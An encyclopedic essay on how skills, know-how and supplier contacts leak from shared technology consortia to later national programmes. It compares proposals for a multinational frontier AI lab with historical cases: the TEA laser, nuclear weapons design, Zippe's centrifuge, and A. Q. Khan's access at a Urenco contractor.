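# Capability leakage from shared technology consortia to later national programmes

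## What a shared project can pass on to later national programmes

Capability leakage is the movement, lawful or not, of skills, know-how or supplier contacts from a shared technology project to a programme outside it. The shared project is a consortium, which several states or firms fund, staff and govern together. The outside programme is usually a national programme, a later effort to build the same technology under one country's control, run by the state or a firm it backs. Leakage has long been a concern in nuclear technology. It has become one again with artificial intelligence, because some researchers and governments now want countries that cannot afford a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to build one together. If they do, many staff will learn how to build such a model, and some will later work for somebody else.

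### The case for building together

In November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues made one such proposal in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argued that mid-sized economies with good researchers and some computing power could reach the frontier together but not alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the paper's twenty-nine authors.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and using the model to printing copies. Printing costs grow with the number of readers, so each country can pay for its own copies, but writing the book costs the same for five million readers as for five hundred million. Ten countries that each train their own model therefore pay the training cost ten times for roughly the same model.

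Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. They repeat a warning from Epoch AI, the research group whose data they use, that such figures need caution. They also estimate that the hardware in place in October 2025 amounted to 79,000 "H100 equivalents" (a unit named after an Nvidia chip) in the G7 countries excluding the United States, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

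Researchers look more plentiful. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that count includes anyone who grew up in Canada or India and has spent a whole career in California, so it measures ties to mid-sized economies and is weak evidence of who would move.

The proposal also grades the alternatives. A country can buy access to closed foreign models, adopt open ones, back a national champion (a private firm that a government favours as its own supplier), or join a partnership. National champions rate poorly because they are behind the frontier, expensive for each country, and wasteful in duplicating one another's infrastructure. The partnership rates best on every count. These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they appear in a table adapted from another group's paper, to which the authors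 added the partnership row. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) shares their starting point that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, but that such countries can keep some technological freedom of action collectively.

The partnership Abecassis and colleagues propose could replace national efforts or prepare countries for them. They expect member countries' companies to stop duplicating the foundation and specialise in applications built on the shared model, much as firms rely on public utilities instead of generating their own power. But they also list what members would gain even if the partnership never reached the frontier: talent back from abroad, good datasets, and "domestic AI ecosystems capable of deep technical engagement with frontier capabilities". These gains are most of what a national programme needs. The proposal would also have members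 share the industrial secrets they develop together. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues count wider diffusion as a benefit, since members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding the technology.

A government that pays into a consortium and ends up with capable engineers at home has had a return on its money, so its treasury may see no conflict between the shared project and a later national programme. A partner that hoped to keep the group together will see the same engineers as a loss, as will anyone who wants few organisations in the world to be able to build the most powerful models.

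### A project now under way

Europe has started something of this kind on a smaller scale. On 2 December 2026, the French presidency (Élysée) announced the European Future AI Initiative in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory. The launch came later than expected, as *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in January that it would take place at the end of March. The laboratory was planned as a non-profit, and MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed its early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, AI for physical machines, and "world models", which predict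 how an environment will change.

The project's funding is modest. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* put the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The states have yet to settle their individual contributions, according to Paperjam's *IA*. The think tank CFG had welcomed the plan as the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. But CFG estimated that its own proposal, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, would need €30–35 billion over the first three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding.

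Size matters for leakage because a laboratory too small to train a frontier model cannot teach anyone how to train one. It could still produce good researchers with new ideas. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* described the seven-country venture as a way to foster new European startups. If that is its purpose, it is a sign of success when people leave with what they have learned.

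According to the same report, President Macron also presented pledges from eight large companies at the Paris meeting where the seven countries launched their laboratory. The French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, ASML, promised to build European computing capacity for advanced models. This suggests that a shared project need not replace national efforts, since France, at least, is paying into the laboratory without giving up on its leading AI firm. One week's announcements cannot settle the matter, and the laboratory does not yet have staff who could leave for a national programme.

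### What can leak, and to whom

A shared project can pass on written secrets, such as source code, drawings, training recipes and, in AI, a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system. These are codified knowledge, which anyone with access can copy without understanding it. A thief who copies the weights has a working model the same day. Making the next model is harder, although Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier models to speed up AI research. The better models get at this, the more useful a copied file is to someone with little experience.

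Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, during a months-long training run, somebody has to judge whether a sudden jump in the error rate is harmless or means that the run has failed. The people who judge this well have usually watched a run fail before, and they may not be able to explain what they look for.

Running a large project is also a skill, and few people in any consortium acquire it. Those who do know how to divide the work between teams, what to order a year ahead, and when to abandon an approach that a whole department has worked on. A country could recruit fifty excellent engineers and still have no one with this experience.

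A shared project can also pass on supplier contacts. A newcomer may know exactly which component it needs but not which firm makes it well, what a fair price is, or whom to call. Former consortium staff know these things. They can easily share a list of suppliers, but a supplier may not be willing to deal with a stranger, so this kind of leak often depends on a personal relationship.

Where the knowledge goes matters as much as its form. A member leak carries it to a programme in a member country, while an outsider leak carries it to a country outside the consortium. In one outsider leak, Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge know-how home to Pakistan from a supplier to Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. Member leaks are often legal, and a government may have joined the consortium partly to obtain the knowledge. Outsider leaks more often involve theft or a broken contract, though an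 engineer who emigrates and takes a job is usually doing nothing wrong.

Companies complicate this division. OpenEuroLLM, an earlier European project to build language models jointly, includes national AI firms. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* listed Germany's Aleph Alpha Research and France's LightOn among the participants, alongside universities and supercomputing centres. Firms like these can gain know-how from the project without anyone changing jobs. One of the project's two leaders, Peter Sarlin, co-founded the Finnish laboratory Silo AI, which the American chipmaker AMD had bought for $665 million. When a participating firm has a foreign owner, it is hard to say whether the owner counts as part of the membership.

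### From a trained person to a working programme

Before a leak can lead to a national programme, someone has to learn something useful, leave the shared project, find a sponsor, get resources, and build something that works, and any of these steps can fail.

People who work on a large project do not automatically learn how all of it works. The work is finely divided, so someone who spends three years cleaning training data may learn little about the rest. How much people learn also depends on how the project is laid out. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, so that enough talented people work side by side. People at such a facility would see more of the whole project than people spread across ten sites, each with its own piece.

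Someone whose home institution lent them to the project for a fixed term may leave without having to decide to. Finding a sponsor is harder, because a ministry, army or investor has to want the technology enough to back a team that has not yet built it. Sometimes the sponsor comes first and sends the person to the project to learn. The new programme also needs chips, electricity, specialised industry and several years of salaries, and even with all of these it can fail for ordinary technical reasons.

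If each of the five steps succeeds half the time, one trained person in thirty-two ends up in a working national programme. The chance that at least one of two hundred former staff succeeds is lower than the near-certainty this rate implies, because they compete for the same few sponsors and their chances are not independent. If no minister in their country is interested, none of them will produce a programme.

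### Two opposed effects

A consortium can make a member less inclined to start a national programme, since a member with guaranteed access to a good shared model has less reason to pay for a second one, and its budget has already gone into the pool. If the member did start one, though, the programme would be more likely to succeed, because the member now has trained people, supplier contacts and perhaps hardware. The European laboratory, for example, would draw on national supercomputers, which would presumably stay where they are if the partners fell out.

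A short formula keeps the two effects apart:

**expected national programmes = members × probability of wanting one × probability of success**

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. The probability of success applies only to members that want a programme and try to build one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Case | Members | Wants a programme | Succeeds if it tries | Expected programmes |
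|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A pool that holds | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A pool that collapses | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

While the pool holds, it slightly reduces the number of national programmes, even though every member has become much better at building one. When it collapses, members regain their old motives for building their own programmes and keep the skills they gained, so the expected number is two and a half times what it would have been without the pool.

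The result for a pool that holds is fragile. Only a third as many members want their own programme (0.1 instead of 0.3), so the two effects cancel out if the chance of success triples from 0.2 to 0.6. Above that chance, the pool adds national programmes even while it survives. The risk of collapse can reverse the result at a lower chance of success. If the pool has a probability *q* of collapsing, the expected number of national programmes is 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 1.5 × *q*, or 0.5 + *q*. This passes the no-pool figure of 0.6 once the risk of collapse exceeds one in ten, and consortia of sovereign states have political quarrels often enough that the risk can easily exceed that. An early collapse adds fewer programmes because people have had less time to learn. If the chance of success had only reached 0.3 by then, the expected number would be 0.9, still above the no-pool figure.

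Treating all ten members alike gives too low an expected number of programmes when the countries that want one are also the ones most able to build it, as is usually the case. If two large members each want a programme with probability 0.9 and would succeed with probability 0.6, while the probabilities for each of the eight small members are 0.15 and 0.1, the averages are still 0.3 and 0.2. Using those averages in the formula gives 0.6 expected programmes, but adding up the countries individually gives 1.2.

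The formula also leaves out countries outside the consortium. They have no share in the joint model, so the consortium gives them little reason to drop their own plans and may even alarm them into starting some. Only the skills effect reaches them, and it can only add programmes. Cheap licences for non-members might change this. Otherwise, a consortium could keep its members together and still increase the number of countries with the technology.

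### Learning races between partners

Management scholars studied a commercial version of this problem when large firms began to form alliances with their competitors. Gary Hamel's *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning within International Strategic Alliances* (1991) examined nine such alliances. Partners often joined to acquire each other's skills as well as to make a product, and some were better at this than others. Hamel attributed the differences to whether a firm meant to learn, how open its partner was, and how receptive its own people were. The firm that learned faster came to need its partner less and gained bargaining power. Hamel warned against judging an alliance by how long it lasts, since one partner may have got everything it wanted from a short one.

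Tarun Khanna, Ranjay Gulati and Nitin Nohria (1998), in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances*, proposed a theory of when partners race to learn from each other. They distinguished common benefits, which partners earn by applying together what they have learned, from private benefits, which one partner earns by using the other's skills in business outside the alliance. Common benefits require both partners to have learned enough, but whoever finishes first can start earning private benefits and may see no point in waiting for the other. The higher the private benefits are relative to the common ones, the harder each side races and the sooner the alliance is in danger.

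The more a firm sells in markets its alliance doesn't cover, the more outside uses it has for what it learns there. For states, this suggests that a member with its own AI companies, such as France, has more to gain privately from a shared laboratory than a member with hardly any, and more reason to move its people through the laboratory quickly. It also suggests that a consortium would hold together if its joint model were so good that members would lose a lot by leaving. In terms of the formula, large common benefits keep the wish for a national programme low, and a learning race is one way a pool can collapse.

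The comparison with firms has limits. In most of Hamel's alliances, one partner already had the skill and the other wanted it. Members of a frontier AI consortium would mostly be learning to do something none of them could do before, so there is no obvious teacher who might come to resent the others. States are also slower to leave a treaty than firms are to end a contract.

### Absorptive capacity

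Two members of a consortium can send equally gifted people to the same laboratory and gain very different things from it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) explains why this happens to firms. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Research spending therefore produces both new results and the ability to understand other people's results. For a national programme, the idea must also cover the skills, industry and money that a recipient needs before it can use what leaks to it.

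Cohen and Levinthal also warned that in a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing early may later fail even to notice which developments matter, and that catching up gets harder the longer it waits. By that argument, a small country would get little from a consortium beyond the use of the model if it joined instead of doing its own research and had nobody at home who could follow what its delegates reported.

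Absorptive capacity also makes the lopsided example above more realistic. The members that learn most from a shared project are those with strong laboratories and industry of their own, and they are also the most likely to want a national programme and to have the money for one. Leakage should therefore concentrate in a few countries that might have built a national programme without it.

### What would have happened anyway

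To say that a consortium caused a later national programme, one has to know whether and when that programme would have succeeded without the consortium. This is the main difficulty with all the evidence on the subject, because nobody can observe the same country both as a member and as a non-member over the same period.

Even when membership greatly improves the chance of success, some members would have succeeded without it. In the invented example used earlier, membership raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5, so about fifty of a hundred members that try will succeed. If membership never spoils a programme that would otherwise have worked, about twenty of those fifty would have succeeded anyway. Even if a historian found former consortium staff in all fifty programmes, it would be wrong to credit the consortium with making those twenty possible, though it may have saved some of them years.

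Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem, because countries do not join at random. Those that sign up for an AI laboratory already care about AI and have people who can contribute, so they would probably build more than non-members even without joining. Recruitment also makes leakage harder to trace in AI. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" researchers from leading companies abroad. Someone who learned to train large models in San Francisco, spent two years at a European laboratory and then started a national firm in Warsaw would appear in the records as leakage from the European laboratory, even though most of the know-how came from California.

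The evidence is also biased in the opposite direction. A national programme that a government quietly dropped because the shared one was good enough leaves no factory, no staff and often no paperwork. Lists of famous leaks include only programmes that somebody built, not those that a consortium prevented. They are therefore useful for studying how much members learn from a consortium, but they contain hardly any evidence of how much it reduces members' desire for programmes of their own.

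Two checks can still help show how much a leak contributed to a programme. One is to establish how far the programme had got before the person with outside experience arrived, and what the team still had to work out afterwards. The other is to compare its dates with those of a similar country that tried the same thing without the consortium. These comparisons rarely give a precise figure, but they can distinguish a programme that depended on what leaked from one that was already close to its goal.

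## Field studies and interviews on know-how that moves only with people

A consortium could protect its technology by guarding its files only if documents were enough to rebuild a complex machine. Otherwise, it also matters where its staff go next. Sociologists and historians have studied whether documents are enough by following people who tried to copy something that already worked elsewhere. Many of these people were very able, and some had detailed descriptions of what they wanted to build.

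### Copying a laser

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser, a gas laser that ran at a much higher pressure than anyone else had managed. It fitted easily into a room and cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that a laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

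In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. He found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Every laboratory in the study except the inventors' learned to build a working laser from another that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or transfers of staff. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved somebody spending a long period at the other laboratory. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, although several had tried. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

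In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later gave an example of what the papers lacked. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but it doesn't show how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire too long. Its inductance, which slows a sudden rise in current, is then too high for the laser to work. People who have visited a working laser build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

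Laboratories that had built working lasers did not always know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British group shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to the other laboratories could have saved the first British group perhaps six months and £2,000.

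But authors also left details out on purpose. A member of the inventing laboratory told Collins that an article always proves its authors built the device but never includes enough for a reader to build it. This weakens the study as evidence about tacit knowledge, because a withheld detail may be easy to write down. A consortium's internal files would contain many such details, so an engineer who left with copies would start well ahead of the readers Collins studied.

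Collins did not claim that working from papers was impossible. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, so independent invention was clearly possible. A later article gave scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. Everyone in the study could telephone somebody who had a working laser, and few people with that option would spend years struggling with papers.

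Collins also studied a second case, in which contact was harder to arrange. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the result, succeeding only in 1999. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Skills that fade

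Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked the same question about nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists, about unclassified matters only.

American weapon designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, but they told the interviewers that even their best programs left out important physics. Knowing when to trust a program took judgement, which newcomers acquired by working beside older designers and comparing predictions with test results. The interviewees said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

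MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Skills decay without practice, and people who have lost a skill cannot teach it. After a pause of perhaps two generations, a country might have to reinvent much of the work even if it still had every drawing. Their interviewees remembered a mild version of this from the three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who stayed came to trust their calculations more. When testing resumed, the results showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the requirements for making disarmament hard to reverse.

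Skills also fade with disuse, which limits what a consortium can leak. An engineer who returns to a country with no similar project has nowhere to practise, and the skill may have faded by the time a government wants it.

Some of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress judgement, since designers develop it through tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this, but found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked for evidence in the history of countries that had to learn for themselves what the Americans already knew.

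| Programme | Start | First test | Years taken | Had people from an earlier design team | Tried to copy an existing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its leader said his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, and they helped write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. In 1944, British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952,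 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

These dates fit poorly with the view that personal contact is decisive, because Britain had the veterans and took a year longer than the Soviet Union. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while other British organisations resisted releasing skilled staff. Money and political will can therefore matter more than twenty experienced people. Each country also spent part of the time producing its nuclear material, so the dates can't show how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted as evidence against the strongest version of their argument.

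Materials were not a problem for Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, because it could draw on the national stock. It also had access to Los Alamos's documents, though relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately chosen a new kind of design, so the failures are weaker evidence about copying than they seem.

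### Gernot Zippe's centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins at high speed to separate uranium isotopes for reactor fuel or weapons. The American wartime bomb project gave up on it in 1944 because Jesse Beams's group at the University of Virginia could not make it work well enough. Fourteen years later, an Austrian engineer, Gernot Zippe, came to the same university and built one that ran reliably.

Zippe learned to build gas centrifuges in Soviet detention. In the summer of 1946, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne took him from a detention camp to a research institute in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where Zippe led the experimental work on rotors. The Soviet Union released him in 1956, and he went to work for the German firm Degussa. The US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington for a full briefing early in 1957 and recruited him the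 next year, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). From 1958 to 1960 he worked in Virginia, repeating his Soviet work from memory.

Zippe brought a much simpler design than any the Americans or Germans were working on. It needed no special materials, and it improved on Beams's machines mainly through a few pieces of clever but ordinary engineering. The nuclear security researcher R. Scott Kemp, whose history of the centrifuge Wellerstein summarises in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), found that engineers had invented most of these solutions around 1900. Beams could have used them during the war. Zippe's advantage was that, after about a decade on the Soviet project, he knew which of the many possible approaches would work.

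Passing this on took much less time than learning it. Zippe and his American colleagues issued a report on the machine in 1958, and Zippe wrote a further progress report dated 1 July 1959. Both were unclassified, and between them they contained diagrams and photographs. The reports codified what had been one man's skill and made it available to people who had never met him. American officials tried to make the technology secret again in 1960, but the reports were already out and European scientists were free to continue. Zippe went back to Germany and Degussa, which was making centrifuges experimentally, as Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, credit the Virginia work with leading to a new generation of machines in the United States and in the three countries that formed Urenco.

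It is harder to say what would have happened without Zippe. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff considered West Germany's centrifuge programme the most advanced in the world, but Zippe had been working for a German firm since 1956, so the programme's lead does not show that the Germans could have managed without him.

The next group, at the American contractor Union Carbide, learned even faster. The Commission paid the company to develop the Soviet design further. Within fifteen months, a team of at most fifteen people had learned to make every component and had run a set of linked centrifuges at 80 per cent efficiency. As of February 1960, Union Carbide's own analysts had seen no sign that anyone had successfully linked even two centrifuges. The Commission had also sponsored Zippe's work, so the team's success does not show what strangers could have done with the published reports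 alone.

Union Carbide also estimated how much time such knowledge would save other countries. In 1964 it thought a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if it had some technical knowledge of American developments. A moderately industrial country would need about nine years, or seven with that knowledge. It thought a country with little industry could not build a plant alone, but might in about nine years with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of the American work. The National Security Archive published these figures from declassified documents. They are engineers' forecasts, and they do not show how much of the time saved would come from learning from people rather than from documents.

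The Soviet project trained foreign specialists for years and then let them go home, as consortia routinely do, although it was not a consortium itself.

### Copying without contact

All these cases support the view that contact makes copying faster, but they do not show that copying is impossible without it. France and China tested nuclear weapons without anyone from an earlier design team, and rivals were close behind the Canadians in developing the laser. Dennis probably gives the fairest summary in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but the lack of it is unlikely to stop a determined government.

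Better tools and manuals also reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories at first depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now they buy a machine and train people to use it. Centrifuges have also spread, with Kemp counting at least twenty countries that have built or acquired them. He thinks nearly any state could.

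Buying tools is not always enough. Iraq bought much of the specialised equipment for a nuclear weapon from Western companies, but a programme that seems to have begun in the mid-1970s had still not produced one by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi point to a shortage of skilled people. They also note that an Israeli air raid disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981 and left the country with a harder route to a weapon, so the shortage of skill was not its only difficulty.

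Copyists have two further advantages that no secrecy rule can remove. They know that the technology can be made to work, so a government has reason to think the money may be well spent, and engineers have reason to persist after early failures. They may also find the skills in a neighbouring industry. For example, much of the experience a weapon designer needs exists in civilian nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that tacit knowledge seemed to matter less for hydrogen bombs than for the first atomic bomb. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had.

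### What one leaver can carry

Even if know-how moves with people, one engineer may not be able to take very much of it. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, because the practical problems were too varied for any small group to solve. Later weapon designers also depended on one another. Senior colleagues reviewed every design at length before it went into production, so even the best designer held only part of the judgement that made the weapons work. In a review of Collins's later work, Taber (2013) explains that Collins takes a similar view of tacit knowledge in general, holding that an important part of it belongs to groups and not to individuals.

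Zippe did not have to create a team, so he is not the counterexample he seems to be. Beams's university had worked on centrifuges since the 1930s, and Zippe supplied what it was missing. The cyclotron, a particle accelerator, spread in a similar way. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers, yet builders elsewhere often could not get one working without a former member of the group. Dennis recounts that when Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked. One newcomer was enough because Tuve already had a strong laboratory.

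One person who leaves is therefore most useful to a country that already has most of a team. If training a frontier AI model takes hundreds of specialists, a country starting from nothing would need to recruit a whole group. A consortium makes this easier than most employers do, because each member can send a delegation and later recall it as a group. A government planning a national programme would place its people in as many departments as it could. British scientists worked in many divisions of Los Alamos, but there were still parts of the work that none of them had seen.

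## Urenco and Pakistan's enrichment programme

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo and pooled their work on gas centrifuges in a consortium called Urenco. They wanted to make reactor fuel, but knew from the start that the same technology could make material for bombs. They set up a joint committee to supervise the project, and anyone from another country needed its consent to see confidential information. By 1975, a Pakistani metallurgist had seen a good deal of this information. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the British parliament that nobody had asked the committee about him (Hansard, 1979).

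The metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, never for Urenco itself. Each country took part through an industrial partner, and the Dutch one, Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), gave some of its work to outside firms, including an Amsterdam engineering consultancy called FDO. Khan started at FDO in May 1972, according to David Albright's *Peddling Peril*, a history of the nuclear black market.

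### Three years at a contractor

Khan visited Urenco's Dutch plant, at Almelo, within a week of taking the job. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of the British government's file on the affair, describes some of what he did later. FDO lent him to Almelo as a translator, and he spent 16 days on the details of a German centrifuge that the site was going to produce. He also spent some days in a part of the site known as the "brain box", and he could enter the production area, where somebody saw him carrying a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, and he and his wife translated them in the evenings.

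The file gives two accounts of Khan's security clearance. In one, he was not supposed to see anything above "restricted" but received secret papers because of a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch cleared him for secret work, and a security officer later had to retire for not telling the joint committee. In both accounts, the Dutch did not involve their partners.

Dutch officials checked Khan's background. They also asked the Belgian security service, which had nothing on him, as interior minister Johan Remkes told the Dutch parliament in 2006. There may have been nothing to find, since the British file contains no sign that Khan joined FDO to spy. Albright describes him as already bitter about the West and humiliated by Pakistan's defeat in the war of December 1971, but *Part 1* treats India's nuclear test in 1974, two years after he started, as the likelier turning point. A check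 at hiring can't catch a motive acquired later. Officials also assumed that anyone with a clearance could safely see information useful for weapons, although the clearance system was not designed to stop proliferation.

Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, became suspicious of Khan. In mid-1975, Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. Veerman said he was also offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. He made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. In *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), the Dutch interior ministry accepted that he made these calls but could not establish whether he named Khan. Veerman gave the company a detailed account only in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left, with a member of the security service present.

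Khan lost his access to the centrifuge project in 1975 because a security official at the economics ministry wanted him off it. He left for Pakistan that December. In mid-1977, Veerman received a letter from Khan asking for photographs of material that was a state secret, and showed it to FDO's management. Veerman later told the security service that someone at the firm had suggested burning the letter because it could be dangerous for FDO if the police got hold of it. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, officially for lack of work. Decades later, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that his warnings had probably played a part in the dismissal.

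### What Khan obtained

A working party of Dutch officials investigated the affair in 1979, and parliament received an edited version of its report in 1980. The economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, released the main text only in November 2005, with names removed, as he explained in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2005). The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) followed in December with several appendices. A month later, ministers answered questions about it in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The evidence is much stronger for some of the things Khan allegedly obtained than for others.

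| What Khan obtained | Main source | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of secret designs | Bos working group; the British file | Firm |
| Copies of drawings | Dutch ministers, who contradict one another | Disputed |
| Names of suppliers, and contacts with them | Brinkhorst in the Tweede Kamer; Pakistan's later purchases | Firm |
| Working experience | His three years at FDO, which nobody disputes | Firm, but its depth is unclear |
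| Further details after he left | His letters to Veerman, now with the security service | Firm that he asked, less clear what he received |

The designs Khan saw included the 4-M, a Dutch centrifuge more advanced than the models mentioned in earlier accounts. The Dutch nuclear history site Kernenergie in Nederland (2004) reproduces an investigation by the radio programme Argos, which had obtained the secret report and found that officials had known this since 1979. The version of the report for parliament didn't mention the 4-M. Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005) adds that experts quoted in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* saw parts of the 4-M in Pakistan's first export model. This evidence is useful because it comes from the machines rather than from anyone's memory of what Khan read. But it doesn't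 establish whether he carried the design out himself, and the campaign group asked at the time whether someone else had leaked it.

Many accounts, including the National Security Archive's, state as fact that Khan stole blueprints. In 2004, the Dutch foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote that the discovery of old Urenco designs in Iran and Libya strengthened the "serious suspicion" that Khan had stolen blueprints. Brinkhorst, in the same government, told parliament in January 2006 that Khan had probably taken none. He argued that Khan had mostly reconstructed what he had learned, and noted that Khan kept writing to former colleagues to ask for details. Someone with a complete set of drawings would have had fewer questions. A Green MP, Farah Karimi, replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found matching blueprints in Iran. Brinkhorst said that the agency had no information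 that Dutch blueprints had turned up in Khan's network.

Both accounts could be partly right, since Khan could have obtained some of the drawings but not others. He had documents at home for long stretches and asked a photographer to copy drawings there, so he clearly wanted copies and had the chance to make them. Brinkhorst also had an interest in playing the matter down, because Karimi was asking for a parliamentary inquiry.

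What Khan learned about suppliers is much less disputed. Brinkhorst said that Khan took home contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. He also said the government had kept the 1979 report secret because it named UCN's suppliers alongside important components, making it a kind of shopping list. If that list still seemed dangerous in 2005, it must have been very useful when it was new.

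Khan's working experience is the hardest item to judge. He was a trained metallurgist who spent three years at a firm that worked on centrifuges, and he had seen the production area at Almelo. This gave him far more experience than anyone could have gained from published reports, but far less than Gernot Zippe, who had spent a decade building the machines. Khan had translated descriptions of other people's work, and there is little sign that he had ever been responsible for getting a group of centrifuges to run.

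### The inquiry and the trial

After Khan lost his access in 1975, Dutch officials made a limited inquiry and decided they had no grounds to do more. In a 2006 debate, the justice minister, Piet Hein Donner, defended that decision. He said that in the 1970s mere suspicion that somebody was gathering information was not enough to prosecute, and that the evidence became firm only in 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was working on enrichment.

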